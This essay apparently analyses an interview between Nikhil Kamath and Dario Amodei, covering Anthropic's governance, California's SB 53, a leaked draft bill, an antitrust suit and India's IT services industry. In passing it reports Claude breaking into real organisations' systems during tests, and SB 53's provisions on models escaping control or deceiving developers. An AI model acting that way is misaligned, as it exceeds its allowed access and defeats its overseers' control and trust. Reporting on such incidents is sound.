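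The people meant to supervise Amodei also work closely with him. In an essay in June, he thanked Shah, Fontaine and Vas Narasimhan, a director elected by the trust, for comments on his drafts. Asking experienced people for advice is sensible, and it doesn't show that they would hesitate to overrule him. But Daniela Amodei also sits on the committee that nominates directors, under an exemption from Nasdaq's usual rule that the committee's members be independent. The trust is a real obstacle to impatient investors and to one founder acting alone, but it would be much less reliable against seven founders who agreed.

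### Regulatory capture and California's SB 53

Kamath thought regulation could increase the power of the companies it was meant to restrain. If Amodei's warnings led to new rules, he said, "some kind of a regulatory capture" would follow, and new companies would find it harder to enter the market. Amodei said he didn't agree "at all". He gave the example of SB 53, a California law on safety testing and disclosure that Anthropic had supported. He said it exempted every company with less than $500 million a year in revenue.

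AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a copy of the statute, shows that this is only partly right. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. If it and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a "large frontier developer". Frontier developers below that revenue threshold are exempt from the heaviest duties but not from all of them.

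| Duty | Frontier developers with up to $500 million in revenue | Those with more |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a basic report with each new frontier model | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments and of outside testers' involvement | No | Yes |
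| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using models internally | No | Yes |

The basic report, which includes the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, would fit on a page. The deadline for reporting incidents shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. None of these requirements would keep a serious competitor out of the market.

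Few start-ups would reach the first threshold anyway. If a rented chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second and costs $2 an hour, training a model with 10^26 operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost nearly $140 million. A founder who adapts someone else's open model is probably not covered either, because the law defines a developer by the compute it has used or intends to use itself. So Kamath's objection is weak as applied to SB 53, which would not affect the founder he imagines in JP Nagar.

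### A threshold that most Claude models didn't reach

SB 53 may also require less of Anthropic than Amodei implied. He told Kamath that the company was "constraining ourselves and a very small number of additional companies". But Kaplan said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so most of them may not be frontier models under the law. In that case, the law would not require a safety report for them, even though some advanced the frontier.

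There are two reasons for caution. First, the statute counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training, and Kaplan may have counted differently. Second, a single model above the threshold is enough to make Anthropic a large frontier developer, which must publish a safety plan.

The gap is likely to grow. If methods improve sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a model that takes 10^26 operations today could be matched in a year with about 1.7 × 10^25, and the law wouldn't cover the new one. California's legislators expected something like this and told the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and annually after that, whether to change the definitions so that they still fit the most advanced models. But lowering the threshold would bring in smaller companies, which would strengthen Kamath's objection.

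The law also defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly. A model's escape from its developer's control counts if it causes death or injury, and an autonomous cyberattack counts if it contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer can also count if it substantially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in the summer of 2026 probably don't qualify, because the company reported no harm on that scale and no attempt at concealment.

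### From disclosure to mandatory testing

Amodei soon decided that laws like SB 53 were no longer enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026, he explained that he had favoured disclosure while the form of AI's risks was unclear, because a detailed law written too early might have imposed useless requirements and missed the real dangers. He thought the risks had become clearer with Claude Mythos Preview, which had shown how serious a threat AI could be to computer security.

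He now compared AI models to aircraft, which the government can ground if they fail safety tests. Under his proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. This power would apply only to those four dangers and come with protections against political favouritism, to prevent officials from abusing it.

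This proposal would constrain Anthropic much more than SB 53 does, but it also strengthens Kamath's objection. If testing a model cost $10 million, that would be about 0.02% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $47 billion a year, and 20% for one that takes in $50 million. Amodei had assured Kamath that Anthropic's future proposals would also affect only a very small number of companies. Whether that is true of this proposal depends on where the government sets the threshold.

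Amodei applied a similar argument to companies like his own. He cited the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as examples of businesses becoming powerful enough to capture the state, and wrote that AI could not safely be "fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He offered the Long-Term Benefit Trust as one possible answer and said the industry should look for mechanisms that go further. He also suggested that taxes on relevant companies or on capital gains, which would cost him money, could pay for a basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labour. These proposals are more specific than anything he told Kamath.

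### The leaked bill

A draft law that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress was weaker than Amodei's June essay in two important ways. Politico published the confidential text on 16 October 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Amodei had wanted models to be tested by a government agency or by organisations that the government authorises and inspects, but the draft didn't require evaluators to have a licence. He had also wanted the government to be able to block a model that presented unacceptable risks. Under the draft, it could do so only by proving to a court that a catastrophe was imminent.

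Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Their concern about evaluators is understandable, because a company that can hire anyone to test its models has a reason to choose someone lenient. Proving that a catastrophe is imminent would also be very hard before a model's release, when the only evidence is test results and nobody has been harmed. But a court hearing would make it harder for a president to punish a company for political reasons, which Amodei had also worried about.

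The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic answered that this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. One national standard would be simpler for every developer, but a weak one could remove stronger protections that states had already passed.

Kamath worried about rules so heavy that only large companies could afford to comply. The leak shows a kind of regulatory capture he didn't mention, in which large companies use their influence to get rules too light to restrain them. A company that drafts its own regulation has an obvious opportunity to do this. The draft doesn't prove that Anthropic intended to, since it may have asked for what it thought Congress would pass. But its critics could object only because someone leaked the text.

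### The lawsuit over slowing down

Amodei told Kamath that AI companies might occasionally need to slow down a bit, but it can be illegal for them to do so together. On 18 September 2026, people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an unlawful agreement between competitors by publicly supporting slower development (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

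American antitrust law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they sell, because such an agreement leaves customers with nowhere else to go. If one company delays a better model, a subscriber can switch to another, but not if all four delay. Subscribers would have difficulty proving an agreement, because several executives can believe AI is moving too fast without having agreed on anything. Public statements show what each executive thinks, but a court would normally want evidence that the companies had made a deal.

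Amodei had already asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could talk to one another about safety. Altman thought safety work need not wait for one. In November, the US Chamber of Commerce reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance could, for example, make clear that companies may share safety test results, without allowing them to agree on release dates.

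The case for a broad exemption is weak, because companies allowed to agree on when to release models could use the same meetings to protect their profits or keep out competitors. Without an exemption, each company can still slow down alone, as Anthropic did in November when it delayed its next large training run, but it risks losing customers to rivals that don't. A law like the one Amodei proposed in June avoids both problems, because if the government blocks dangerous models from every company, none of them has to make a deal with its competitors.

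## India's role and its IT services industry

Kamath grew up in Bangalore while IT services (building and running software for other companies) were transforming the city. He asked Amodei what India's role would be. In The Singju Post's transcript, Amodei answers that many companies see India as "a place to obtain consumers", whereas Anthropic serves other companies and wants to supply Indian ones with tools. He had met all the major Indian IT companies in October, and Anthropic was beginning to work with most or all of them. He said the Indian companies would be better than Anthropic at consulting, building IT tools and systems integration (getting a client's separate programs to work together), "particularly for the Indian market".

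He also said that Anthropic's users and revenue in India had doubled since October. Anthropic reported the same growth in its Indian run-rate revenue when it opened the Bengaluru office. The company's total run-rate revenue had been growing more than tenfold a year, which means more than doubling every four months, so India was roughly keeping pace with the rest of the business.

Amodei's contrast between Anthropic and consumer companies is also too simple. India is the second-largest market for Claude.ai, the version open to anyone. Nearly half of Claude use in India is for computer and mathematical tasks, so many of these users are probably programmers at work, but Anthropic clearly wants individual users too.

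### The summit and 25% growth

At the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi on 19 February, Amodei said India had "an absolutely central role to play" in both the opportunities and the risks of AI, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Keynote-Dario Amodei* (2026). He said that technology pioneered in India often spreads to other developing countries, and that India, as the world's largest democracy, could help test models for safety. He offered to share Anthropic's data on AI and jobs with the Indian government. He expected AI to "greatly grow the economic pie" but warned that the speed of change might bring a period of disruption.

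Amodei suggested the 25% figure in a panel discussion, not in this speech. He was more tentative than Business Today's description, "a very ambitious prediction", implies. He said of India, "I wonder, you know, could there be 20 or 25% growth", and added that this "sounds absurd". For rich countries he wondered about 10%. He did not say when such growth might start or how long it could last.

An economy growing 25% a year doubles in just over three years and is more than nine times as large after ten. India's economy has lately grown 6 or 7% a year, which nearly doubles it in a decade. China averaged about 10% for three decades. Guyana has grown more than 25% in several recent years, but it has fewer than a million people and had just started producing oil on a large scale.

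Economists often divide growth into its sources with a formula like this one:

output growth = productivity growth + 0.4 × capital growth + 0.6 × labour growth

Suppose productivity improves by a healthy 2% a year, and capital, such as machines and buildings, grows by 10%, which adds 4 points to growth. The other 19 points have to come from labour, so the effective workforce must grow by almost 32% a year. The number of people can't grow that fast, but the number of AI workers might, which is presumably what Amodei had in mind.

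An economist would then have to believe that AI workers can do most of the work India needs. Agriculture makes up nearly a sixth of the Indian economy and employs nearly half of its workers, according to Anthropic. If farm output grew by 5%, the rest of the economy, including construction, transport and electricity, would have to grow by 29% a year. Much of that work is physical, and robots still lag far behind.

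Capital is just as hard to find. If a country's capital is worth 2.5 years of its output and 5% of it wears out each year, the country must invest 75% of its income to make its capital grow by 25% a year. India invests about a third. To close the gap, either AI would have to make existing machines and buildings far more productive, or foreigners would have to pay for most of the new ones. Some of the gains would also leave the country. If an Indian company pays Anthropic $1 million for Claude and produces $3 million more as a result, India's GDP rises by only $2 million.

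Amodei expected more of India than of rich countries because of catch-up growth. The standard argument is that a poorer country can grow quickly by copying methods that already work elsewhere, and AI could help by giving a small-town clinic or a farmer advice previously available only in big cities. This may support growth somewhat above India's recent rate, but 25% growth would require nearly every part of the economy to change at once. India has also been catching up partly by selling skilled work to rich countries for less than they would pay at home, and AI could slow that.

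### How IT services firms earn their money

India's IT industry has annual revenue of $315 billion, according to the Reuters report *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts* (Ishwarbharath, Abhirami and Suresh, 2026). Its largest companies include Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), Infosys, HCLTech and Wipro. A typical client might be a European insurer that needs its claims software maintained. The IT firm assigns a team of many young engineers under a few experienced ones, a structure the industry calls the pyramid. Traditionally the client pays by the hour or by the engineer, so the firm earns more by using more people.

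AI threatens this arrangement because it reduces the number of people a job needs. *AI productivity pushes IT clients to reopen IT services contracts mid-cycle* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) gives the example of a job that used to take five engineers and now takes three. Suppose each engineer costs the firm $28,000 a year and brings in $40,000, and the AI costs nothing.

| Arrangement | Client pays | Firm's costs | Profit |
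|---|---|---|---|
| Five engineers, before AI | $200,000 | $140,000 | $60,000 |
| Three engineers, client pays per engineer | $120,000 | $84,000 | $36,000 |
| Three engineers, client still pays the old fixed price | $200,000 | $84,000 | $116,000 |
| Three engineers, client gets 25% off the fixed price | $150,000 | $84,000 | $66,000 |
| Three engineers, client gets 30% off the fixed price | $140,000 | $84,000 | $56,000 |

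A firm that charges per engineer loses 40% of its revenue and profit, while one that charges a fixed price can nearly double its profit, but only until the client notices. After a price cut of 25 to 30%, which some clients were demanding in 2026, the fixed-price firm makes about its original profit if it finds other work for the two spare engineers or dismisses them. If it keeps them on the payroll with nothing to do, a 30% price cut leaves it with no profit.

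### The man behind the steam engine

Kamath compared the IT firms to the people who operated early steam engines. At first the machine needs an operator, but it gradually becomes so easy to use that it no longer needs one. He asked whether firms that partner with Anthropic today would be like "the man behind the steam engine ten years from now".

Amodei agreed that AI agents would automate more and more, and called this a problem for everyone, including Anthropic. But he expected other advantages to become more important, because the parts of the work that AI has not sped up limit the overall pace (Amdahl's law). Many IT companies are also consultants with "a big web of relationships" in India and abroad. They know how institutions work, so they can get new technology into use faster than an outsider. Kamath was not convinced, because he thought AI agents might soon manage most business relationships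 too.

Kamath's objection depends on three premises: that AI will become easy enough for clients to use alone, that clients pay IT firms mainly to operate the technology, and that demand for new software won't grow fast enough to keep the operators busy. The first is plausible. In February, Anthropic was promoting Rocket, an Indian start-up that uses Claude to let employees with no technical training build finished apps in hours instead of weeks. The second is only partly true, because a bank also pays its IT supplier to take responsibility when something breaks. The third is the most doubtful. The number of steam engine operators grew for much of the nineteenth century because factories and railways kept buying engines. But lift operators disappeared once passengers trusted the buttons, even though cities kept building lifts.

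Amodei's reply assumes that a firm's knowledge of its clients is hard to copy. Some of it is hard to copy, such as which manager can really approve a change. But a model with access to ten years of a client's emails and project records could learn much of it, and the client owns those records. He also assumes that relationships belong to the firm, when a client may care more about two or three people who could leave for a competitor.

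Even if Amodei is right on both points, his answer is about companies, while Kamath also asked what happens to the operator. Suppose a firm has 1,000 people working for one bank, and 50 of them deal with the bank's managers and understand how it runs. If AI does most of the coding and testing, those 50 may become more valuable and the firm may prosper, but their relationships won't keep the other 950 employed. Kamath's objection is therefore stronger than Amodei's reply for workers but weaker for companies, at least while clients still need help to use AI.

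### What clients have demanded since February

By August, clients were asking for much lower prices. Sandeep Kalra, who runs the mid-sized firm Persistent Systems, told Reuters that customers wanted the same work faster and for 25 to 30% less. Some firms were losing work altogether as clients used AI to do it themselves. Mohit Joshi, chief executive of Tech Mahindra, said some rivals were promising prices based on productivity gains of 70 to 80% over five to seven years, which he thought irrational. Infosys said it had walked away from contracts that no longer made economic sense.

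Firms have also moved from charging for hours to charging for results. At TCS, about 80% of contracts in the division that handles clients' finance, human resources and similar work now tie payment to results. That is double the share in late 2023, according to an unnamed source. Cognizant, an American company with much of its workforce in India, agreed to split savings from AI with Daimler Truck. HCLTech agreed to work unpaid for the first year of a contract with the German utility E.ON, and its later payments depend on efficiency gains and other results, according to two people familiar with the deal. Charging for results lets a firm keep some of what AI saves, but the firm loses money if the savings don't arrive.

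Existing contracts gave the firms some protection. In September the research company Gartner told Dhruvaraj that clients were reopening contracts early more often because of AI, but that the practice was not yet widespread. Most of these clients were large companies that could measure what AI had saved. If contracts last several years, much of the effect on prices may come only when they expire.

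The contracts won by smaller firms weaken Amodei's argument about relationships. In April to June, Persistent's revenue rose by 16% and its rival Coforge's by a third, while TCS, Infosys, Wipro and HCLTech grew by 1 to 3%. The four giants presumably have far more relationships, but these have not stopped clients from going elsewhere. The analyst Phil Fersht said smaller firms were winning work partly by quickly assigning senior people to it. So clients still value people they can deal with, as Amodei said, but a new supplier can also provide them.

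### Revenue, profit and hiring

The credit rating company Crisil expected revenue and staff to keep growing slowly in the financial years ending in March 2027 and March 2028, according to Sangeetha (2026), in *Mass Hiring in the IT Sector a Thing of Past*. Crisil director Aditya Jhaver thought mass recruitment was unlikely to return even if revenue growth recovered to more than 10%. Revenue had been growing by low single digits since the year that began in April 2023, well before coding agents were good enough to explain the slow growth. Business Today's *How Indian tech firms are buying their way into the future* (2026) also blames a global slowdown and obstacles to immigration into the United States.

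Profit margins held up better. Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, reports that in July to September TCS kept its operating margin at 24% and Infosys at 21%, while HCLTech, Wipro and Tech Mahindra all improved theirs. But a firm's margin can rise while its revenue falls. In the example of the five engineers, a 30% price cut reduces the firm's revenue by 30%, yet its margin rises from 30% to 40%.

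Growth at the largest firms remained slow, at 2.8% over the year for TCS and 1.5% for Infosys. HCLTech, which grew by 2.6%, said it could "very effectively offset the AI-related deflation", meaning the fall in prices caused by AI. Its advanced AI services brought in $219 million, up 78%, or about $96 million, from a year earlier, when the company's total quarterly revenue was roughly $3.6 billion. HCLTech did offset the lower prices, but nearly all of its growth came from these services.

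India's IT firms are still hiring. The top five added 16,055 employees from April to September 2026, compared with 3,097 in the same months of 2025, according to Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026). The 2025 figure was low largely because TCS was laying off staff, nearly 20,000 according to Business Standard or more than 12,000 according to Reuters. The five firms employ more than a million people, so they grew by at most 1.6% in six months.

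Even so, these figures don't fit the claim that AI has already broken the link between revenue and hiring. Gaurav Vasu of the research company UnearthInsight expects the industry's staff numbers to grow by 3 to 4% this year and its revenue by 2 to 4%, and calls the relationship "largely still linear". If three engineers were doing the work of five across the industry, revenue should be growing much faster than staff numbers. Either the productivity gains are still limited to some projects, or the firms are hiring people they expect to need later.

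The jobs at risk are also different from those in the American payroll data, where young workers fell behind and experienced ones did not. In India, new graduates made up 60 to 65% of the additional staff. Neeti Sharma, head of the recruitment company TeamLease Digital, said the worst losses were among people with five to twelve years' experience in routine work such as manual testing, software maintenance and technical support. New graduates may be safer because their wages are low and firms can train them to use AI from the start. But V. Balakrishnan, a former finance chief of Infosys, thinks the pyramid is finished because coding agents can do the basic work. Wipro had hired only 1,000 graduates by October, though it planned to at least match last year's 7,500.

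### What investors think

Investors were already worried before Amodei arrived. The Cowork plug-ins that alarmed software investors also drove down Indian IT shares, which lost about $50 billion in value in the first two weeks of February, according to The Financial Express' *AI fears wipe out $50b from Indian IT stocks in Feb* (2026). The Nifty IT index, which follows ten Indian IT companies, fell 8.2% in the week ending Friday 13 February. Anthropic opened its Bengaluru office the following Monday. By August, the index had fallen a fifth since the start of the year.

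The index rose in September because of Amodei, who published an essay on Saturday the 12th calling on AI companies to slow the advance of their models. Elon Musk and Sam Altman agreed. Business Standard's *Infosys, TCS to HCL Tech* (2026) reported that the index was up by as much as 5.06% on Tuesday morning, and its later *Indian IT stocks rally as AI caution eases disruption fears* (2026) reported a gain of 4.02%. Neither is a closing figure.

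Indian IT shares often fell when AI companies seemed to be doing well. Business Today's *Infosys, TCS, Coforge shares* (2026) reports that Infosys fell by 2.31% and TCS by 2.09% the day after Anthropic filed to go public, though several brokerages had also downgraded Infosys. On 4 December, HCLTech rose by 3.84% while American technology futures were falling, a pattern that Business Today's *Nasdaq futures tumble! Will domestic IT stocks gain?* (2026) calls the "reverse AI trade".

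If investors believed, as Amodei told Kamath, that better AI would mostly enhance these companies, they had little reason to welcome a slowdown. One explanation that fits his view came from analysts at Choice Institutional Equities, who argued that clients had been putting off projects for fear of choosing technology that would soon be out of date, and that slower progress might persuade them to start spending. But share price movements over a day or two are weak evidence of how an industry will do over ten years, and Ajit Mishra of Religare Broking expected the effect of Amodei's essay to be short-lived.

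Some analysts were more hopeful by the end of the year. The bank Nomura expected the industry's revenue growth to start improving within 12 to 18 months, according to Business Today's *Infosys, TCS, HCL Tech, Wipro, Coforge, Mphasis, Persistent Systems shares* (2026). The brokerage Systematix thought companies would need help connecting AI to their data and running it at scale, according to webindia123's *AI adoption to sustain demand for Indian IT services firms* (2026). But it expected prices for traditional work to come under more pressure first, as webindia123's *AI may deepen pricing pressure on Indian IT services* (2026) reports.

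### Partner or competitor

Anthropic had partnerships with IT services companies when Amodei spoke to Kamath. Cognizant was giving Claude to 350,000 employees around the world, who would use it to update old systems and help clients adopt AI. In the week of the summit, Anthropic also announced that it would build AI agents with Infosys for telecommunications, finance, manufacturing and software development. Anthropic supplies the models, and Infosys contributes its own AI services and its knowledge of these industries. Amodei said there is a big gap between a model that works in a demonstration and one that works in a regulated industry, and that "you need domain expertise" to close it.

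Less than three months later, Anthropic helped set up a company that does similar work. Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026) names the investment firms Blackstone and Hellman & Friedman and the bank Goldman Sachs as the other founding partners. The new company brings Claude into the operations of mid-sized businesses, builds software for them and supports them over the long term, with Anthropic's engineers working alongside its own. Lichtenberg writes in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture* (2026) that the venture puts Anthropic in direct competition with the world's largest consulting firms.

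The choice of partners also weakens Amodei's argument about relationships, which he told Kamath would become increasingly important. Investors in the new company include the Singaporean fund GIC and several large investment firms. GIC (2026) says the company will benefit from their network of hundreds of businesses. An investor that owns a business has a much closer relationship with its managers than an outside contractor does, and Anthropic gained access to many such relationships after the interview.

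Amodei praised Indian firms for knowing the Indian market, but that knowledge is little help with the American clients who provide much of their revenue. Infosys may understand an Indian bank better than Anthropic does, but it has no such advantage with a Blackstone-owned manufacturer in Ohio.

The new company is still a limited threat. It is a separate business aimed at mid-sized clients, while the Indian giants work mainly for very large ones. Persistent and Coforge may have more to fear. An IT firm can also offer clients whichever model suits them best, while the new company exists to sell them Claude. Anthropic doesn't have enough engineers to replace Infosys or Cognizant, so for now it needs partners to reach most large companies. That need will shrink if better models let a small team do what once took hundreds of people. Amodei was sincere enough about partnership to sign large deals,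 but Kamath was right that the firms can't count on Anthropic needing them in ten years.

### Data laws and data centres

Kamath, an investor in an Indian data centre company, asked about countries charging more for their data. Amodei said countries would pass laws requiring personal or confidential data that a company processes for its customers to stay within their borders, and that Europe had already done so. He gave this as one reason to build data centres around the world and to keep *inference*, the running of a finished model, inside each country.

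Laws that forbid data to leave a country would spread inference around the world, but not necessarily training. If a hospital in Chennai used Claude to summarise patients' records, and the law required those records to stay in India, a copy of Claude would have to run on computers there. Anthropic could still train the model in the United States, because training doesn't need the hospital's records. An Indian data centre could therefore run Claude for years without giving India any control over how Anthropic makes it.

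Amodei overstated the European rules. The EU's main privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, generally lets companies send personal data abroad if it remains properly protected there. Many companies keep the data in Europe anyway because that is simpler. India is stricter about payment data, which its central bank has required companies to store in the country since 2018. Data centre investors can reasonably expect rules like these to create demand, but the amount depends on laws that most countries have not yet written.

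India has more bargaining power over data in its own languages. Amodei told Kamath that data for particular languages can still be important, and Anthropic had spent six months improving its training data in ten Indian languages. At the summit he admitted that Claude still didn't serve many farmers well because they speak less common regional languages. Good recordings and texts in those languages are scarce, so whoever collects them may be able to charge for them.

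Strict data laws could also hurt the IT services industry. An engineer in Bengaluru who fixes a German company's billing system may need to see its customers' records. If Germany required those records to stay in the country, the company might have to hire someone there or use an AI model running there. Kamath's data centre could benefit from such laws in India, but similar laws abroad could take work from the IT firms he grew up among.

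## How the interview was received, and the dispute over motive

The first news stories appeared before the episode. Telecomlive, covering the teaser, reported Amodei's tsunami remark alongside his view that a small group of leaders, including himself, should not control AI's future. On the day of release, the Indian news agency IANS sent out a story that opened with the remark, and newspapers in several parts of the country printed it. Lokmat Times had it online by 6.15 that evening as *‘AI tsunami’ is coming, world dangerously underprepared* (2026), and The Free Press Journal published it the next morning as *‘AI Tsunami’ Is Coming; World Dangerously Underprepared* (2026).

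NDTV's television segment *An AI Tsunami Is Coming, And No One’s Ready* also led with the tsunami image, but it mentioned Amodei's optimism about interpretability and alignment. A written NDTV report focused on jobs and quoted at length his advice to "take it one step at a time". Northeast Herald's *As AI takes over tech* (2026) treated the interview as careers advice for students. It also reproduced a post Kamath wrote the day after the interview's release. He said Amodei was at "the absolute top of this new world", but that the conversation had left him with a question about AI companies that weren't yet profitable and had "cukoo valuations".

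American coverage focused more on Amodei himself. In Fortune, Angelo opened with the concentration of power, compared AI companies to the railway companies that imposed standard time zones on North America in 1883, and got to the tsunami warning only halfway through. In *Anthropic CEO Warns of “Tsunami” on Horizon*, published by the technology news site Futurism, Landymore joked that he hadn't known Amodei was a meteorologist, then accused Anthropic of being as hypocritical as its competitors. He also complained that the company kept hinting its models might already be conscious, although Amodei had just told Kamath that he didn't think they were.

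Indian technology leaders had been arguing about AI and jobs since before the interview. On 6 February, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Start Considering Alternative Careers* that Sridhar Vembu, co-founder of the software company Zoho, was advising programmers to think about other ways to earn a living. ThePrint's *India’s CEOs agree AI will transform jobs. They disagree on how* reported that by July Kamath's brother Nithin, who runs Zerodha, had promised not to lay anyone off because of AI; neither he nor Vembu was replying to Amodei.

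### Three headlines and the transcript

The most common headline about jobs came from Telecomlive's *Coding goes away first, engineering takes longer*. The table compares this headline and those from IANS and Fortune with the transcript in The Singju Post.

| Headline | What Amodei said | What the headline left out |
|---|---|---|
| "World Dangerously Underprepared" (The Free Press Journal) | Models are "in my view" close to human intelligence, and society hasn't recognised it | Technical work on controlling AI had gone slightly better than he expected, and his overall outlook hadn't changed |
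| "Deep discomfort" with the "overnight" and accidental concentration of power (Angelo) | He was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with power concentrating "almost overnight, almost by accident" | Both uses of "almost", and the checks he went on to describe |
| "Coding goes away first, engineering takes longer" (Telecomlive) | Nearly the same | The design and management work that he thought might remain for people |

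Telecomlive's headline is the most accurate, although it says Amodei "warns" of this when he was answering a question about careers. Fortune's headline exaggerated, but its article quoted his milder words. The IANS story exaggerated in its text as well as its headline. Amodei never called the world "dangerously underprepared". The story also says he believes AI could take over software engineering "sooner than many expect", but he gave Kamath no date.

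Most of the coverage also left out Kamath's challenges. Fortune printed Amodei's denial that his warnings were marketing but did not mention that Kamath had questioned his sincerity. Landymore accused Anthropic of hypocrisy but did not mention Kamath's similar objection or Amodei's answer.

In August, Amodei complained that social media clips made him sound gloomier than he was to attract clicks, according to Fortune (2026). The same article then misstated his prediction as being that AI could wipe out 50% of white-collar jobs, rather than 50% of entry-level white-collar jobs. His complaint is fair, but the tsunami was his own comparison, and Kamath chose it for both the teaser and the title.

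### "Extremely disorganised"

Another of Amodei's caveats got lost in June, this time in Indian party politics. At the Delhi summit in February, Prime Minister Modi had asked the executives on stage to join hands for a photograph, but Amodei and Sam Altman, who were standing next to each other, did not. The journalist Emily Chang asked Amodei why. According to The Wire's *Narendra Modi Suddenly Telling Everyone to Hold Hands* (2026), he told her that the summit had been "extremely disorganised" and that, at the last minute, the organisers had changed the order in which people stood. He added that he was "not saying anything bad about India in particular", because all summits with heads of state were like this.

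The interview went online on 17 June, and the clip spread two days later, when members of the opposition Congress party began sharing it. Abhishek Singhvi, a Congress politician, said the summit had been for "Artificial Image Management". Amit Malviya of the governing BJP replied that Congress had "conveniently omitted" Amodei's qualification in order to malign a successful event.

Malviya was right about the qualification, but the criticism was reasonable. The Wire describes inadequate Wi-Fi and speakers who missed their sessions because of traffic. People mocked one university for presenting a Chinese-made robot dog as its own invention.

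Chang then asked how the public could trust the people building AI to cooperate on risks to human survival if they couldn't hold hands on a stage.

### Kamath's two challenges

In February, Kamath told Amodei that people "inherently distrust anybody who claims to be doing good". He had been in the room at Davos a month earlier when Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, talked about preventing AI from changing things too quickly. Kamath said such talk creates "more distrust than trust" on social media. He thought Anthropic might be more convincing if it admitted that it had shareholders and wanted a profit.

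He was right about the distrust, since only 15% of Americans in Anthropic's own survey trusted AI companies to make decisions about the technology. In September, Axios described the companies' difficulty. If they say that today's AI will transform people's lives, many people doubt it because of their own experience, but if they say that tomorrow's AI will be far more powerful, people ask why they are racing to build it.

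Kamath also challenged Amodei over whether an AI executive who warns about AI is "a bit like rich people saying capitalism is bad". He said rich people who really believed that would stop accumulating wealth and encourage their friends to do the same. Amodei replied that he doesn't think AI is bad. He compared himself to a rich person who considers capitalism a force for good as long as somebody deals with pollution and inequality. He said developing AI was like steering a car towards a good place while avoiding trees and potholes, which might occasionally mean slowing down.

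This answers the charge of inconsistency well, because a car maker can support speed limits without wanting to abolish cars. It doesn't show that Amodei is sincere, since a car maker could also praise speed limits and keep selling faster cars. He responded to that doubt by asking people to judge Anthropic by its actions. He said that warning about risks was "not in our commercial interest", and conceded that others in the industry might say such things without meaning them.

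### Whether warnings sell AI

Critics had been making the opposite argument since at least May 2025, when Amodei said AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs. CNN's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei is positioning himself as an AI truth-teller* (2025) described a hypothetical soda company head announcing that soda-making had become so good it would ruin the economy. It called Amodei's warnings "more like an ad than a PSA" (public service announcement) and noted that they came days after a major update to Claude.

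CNN also objected that Amodei cited no research. He had described a future in which the economy grows 10% a year while 20% of people have no job. If the number of people working falls from 96 to 80 in every 100 while output rises by 10%, each remaining worker has to produce about 32% more. The labour economist Aaron Sojourner, who put the figure at 30%, called such an increase "wildly unprecedented".

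A warning can help or hurt sales, depending on its content. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws to release publicly. Software companies also learned from this that the model was very good at something they would pay for. Anthropic's disclosure that Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during tests gave the same customers a reason to hesitate. The soda comparison fits the Mythos announcement but not the disclosure of the break-ins, because the break-ins revealed a fault.

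A reputation for caution can be valuable too. A December 2025 Fortune headline credited Anthropic's "safety first approach" with winning over big business. In a New York Times essay in June, *Dear A.I. Companies, the Doom Trolling Needs to Stop*, the computer scientist Cal Newport called AI companies' warnings about the technology "doom trolling". He suggested that the warnings might help companies sell shares and recruit engineers who worry about AI. He also thought that restricting Mythos had strengthened Anthropic's brand.

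Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on AI and other global problems, saw the same decision as a sacrifice, because he thought releasing Mythos would probably have pushed Anthropic's annual revenue into the hundreds of billions of dollars. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, replied that he gave no source for the figure and had ignored the possibility that Anthropic was building excitement about an unfinished model before selling shares. The figure does look much too high, since Anthropic released a version with added safeguards in June and its annualized revenue in September was around $65 billion. Anthropic may still have given up some revenue, though much less than Wiblin thought.

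Anthropic's warnings also brought it trouble that a company using them as advertising would want to avoid. Soon after the June release, the American government put the new models on an export-control list on national security grounds, and Anthropic had to disable access for a time. Newport thinks the company's own reports on the dangers of its products could also be used against it in court. A reader of Newport's *Dear AI Companies*, a shorter version of the essay, pointed out that oil companies had hidden what they knew about climate change. Those companies evidently didn't expect disclosing it to increase their sales.

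Amodei was wrong to suggest that warnings about AI bring no commercial benefit, but the benefits don't show that he is insincere. His motive also has little bearing on whether the warnings are true. CNN had good reason to distrust an executive selling AI, but in 2025 it badly underestimated the technology. It described language models as "quasi-reliable text predictors" that were good for summaries and simple emails, and thought an economic revolution was far off. Eighteen months later, models were proving famous theorems and completing two-fifths of a set of paid freelance projects to a professional standard.

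### The Claude that Anthropic held back

Amodei's main example of a costly action was the decision to hold back Claude in 2022 for fear of an arms race. He called the situation a "one-time overhang", meaning that a few companies briefly had much more capable AI than the public knew about.

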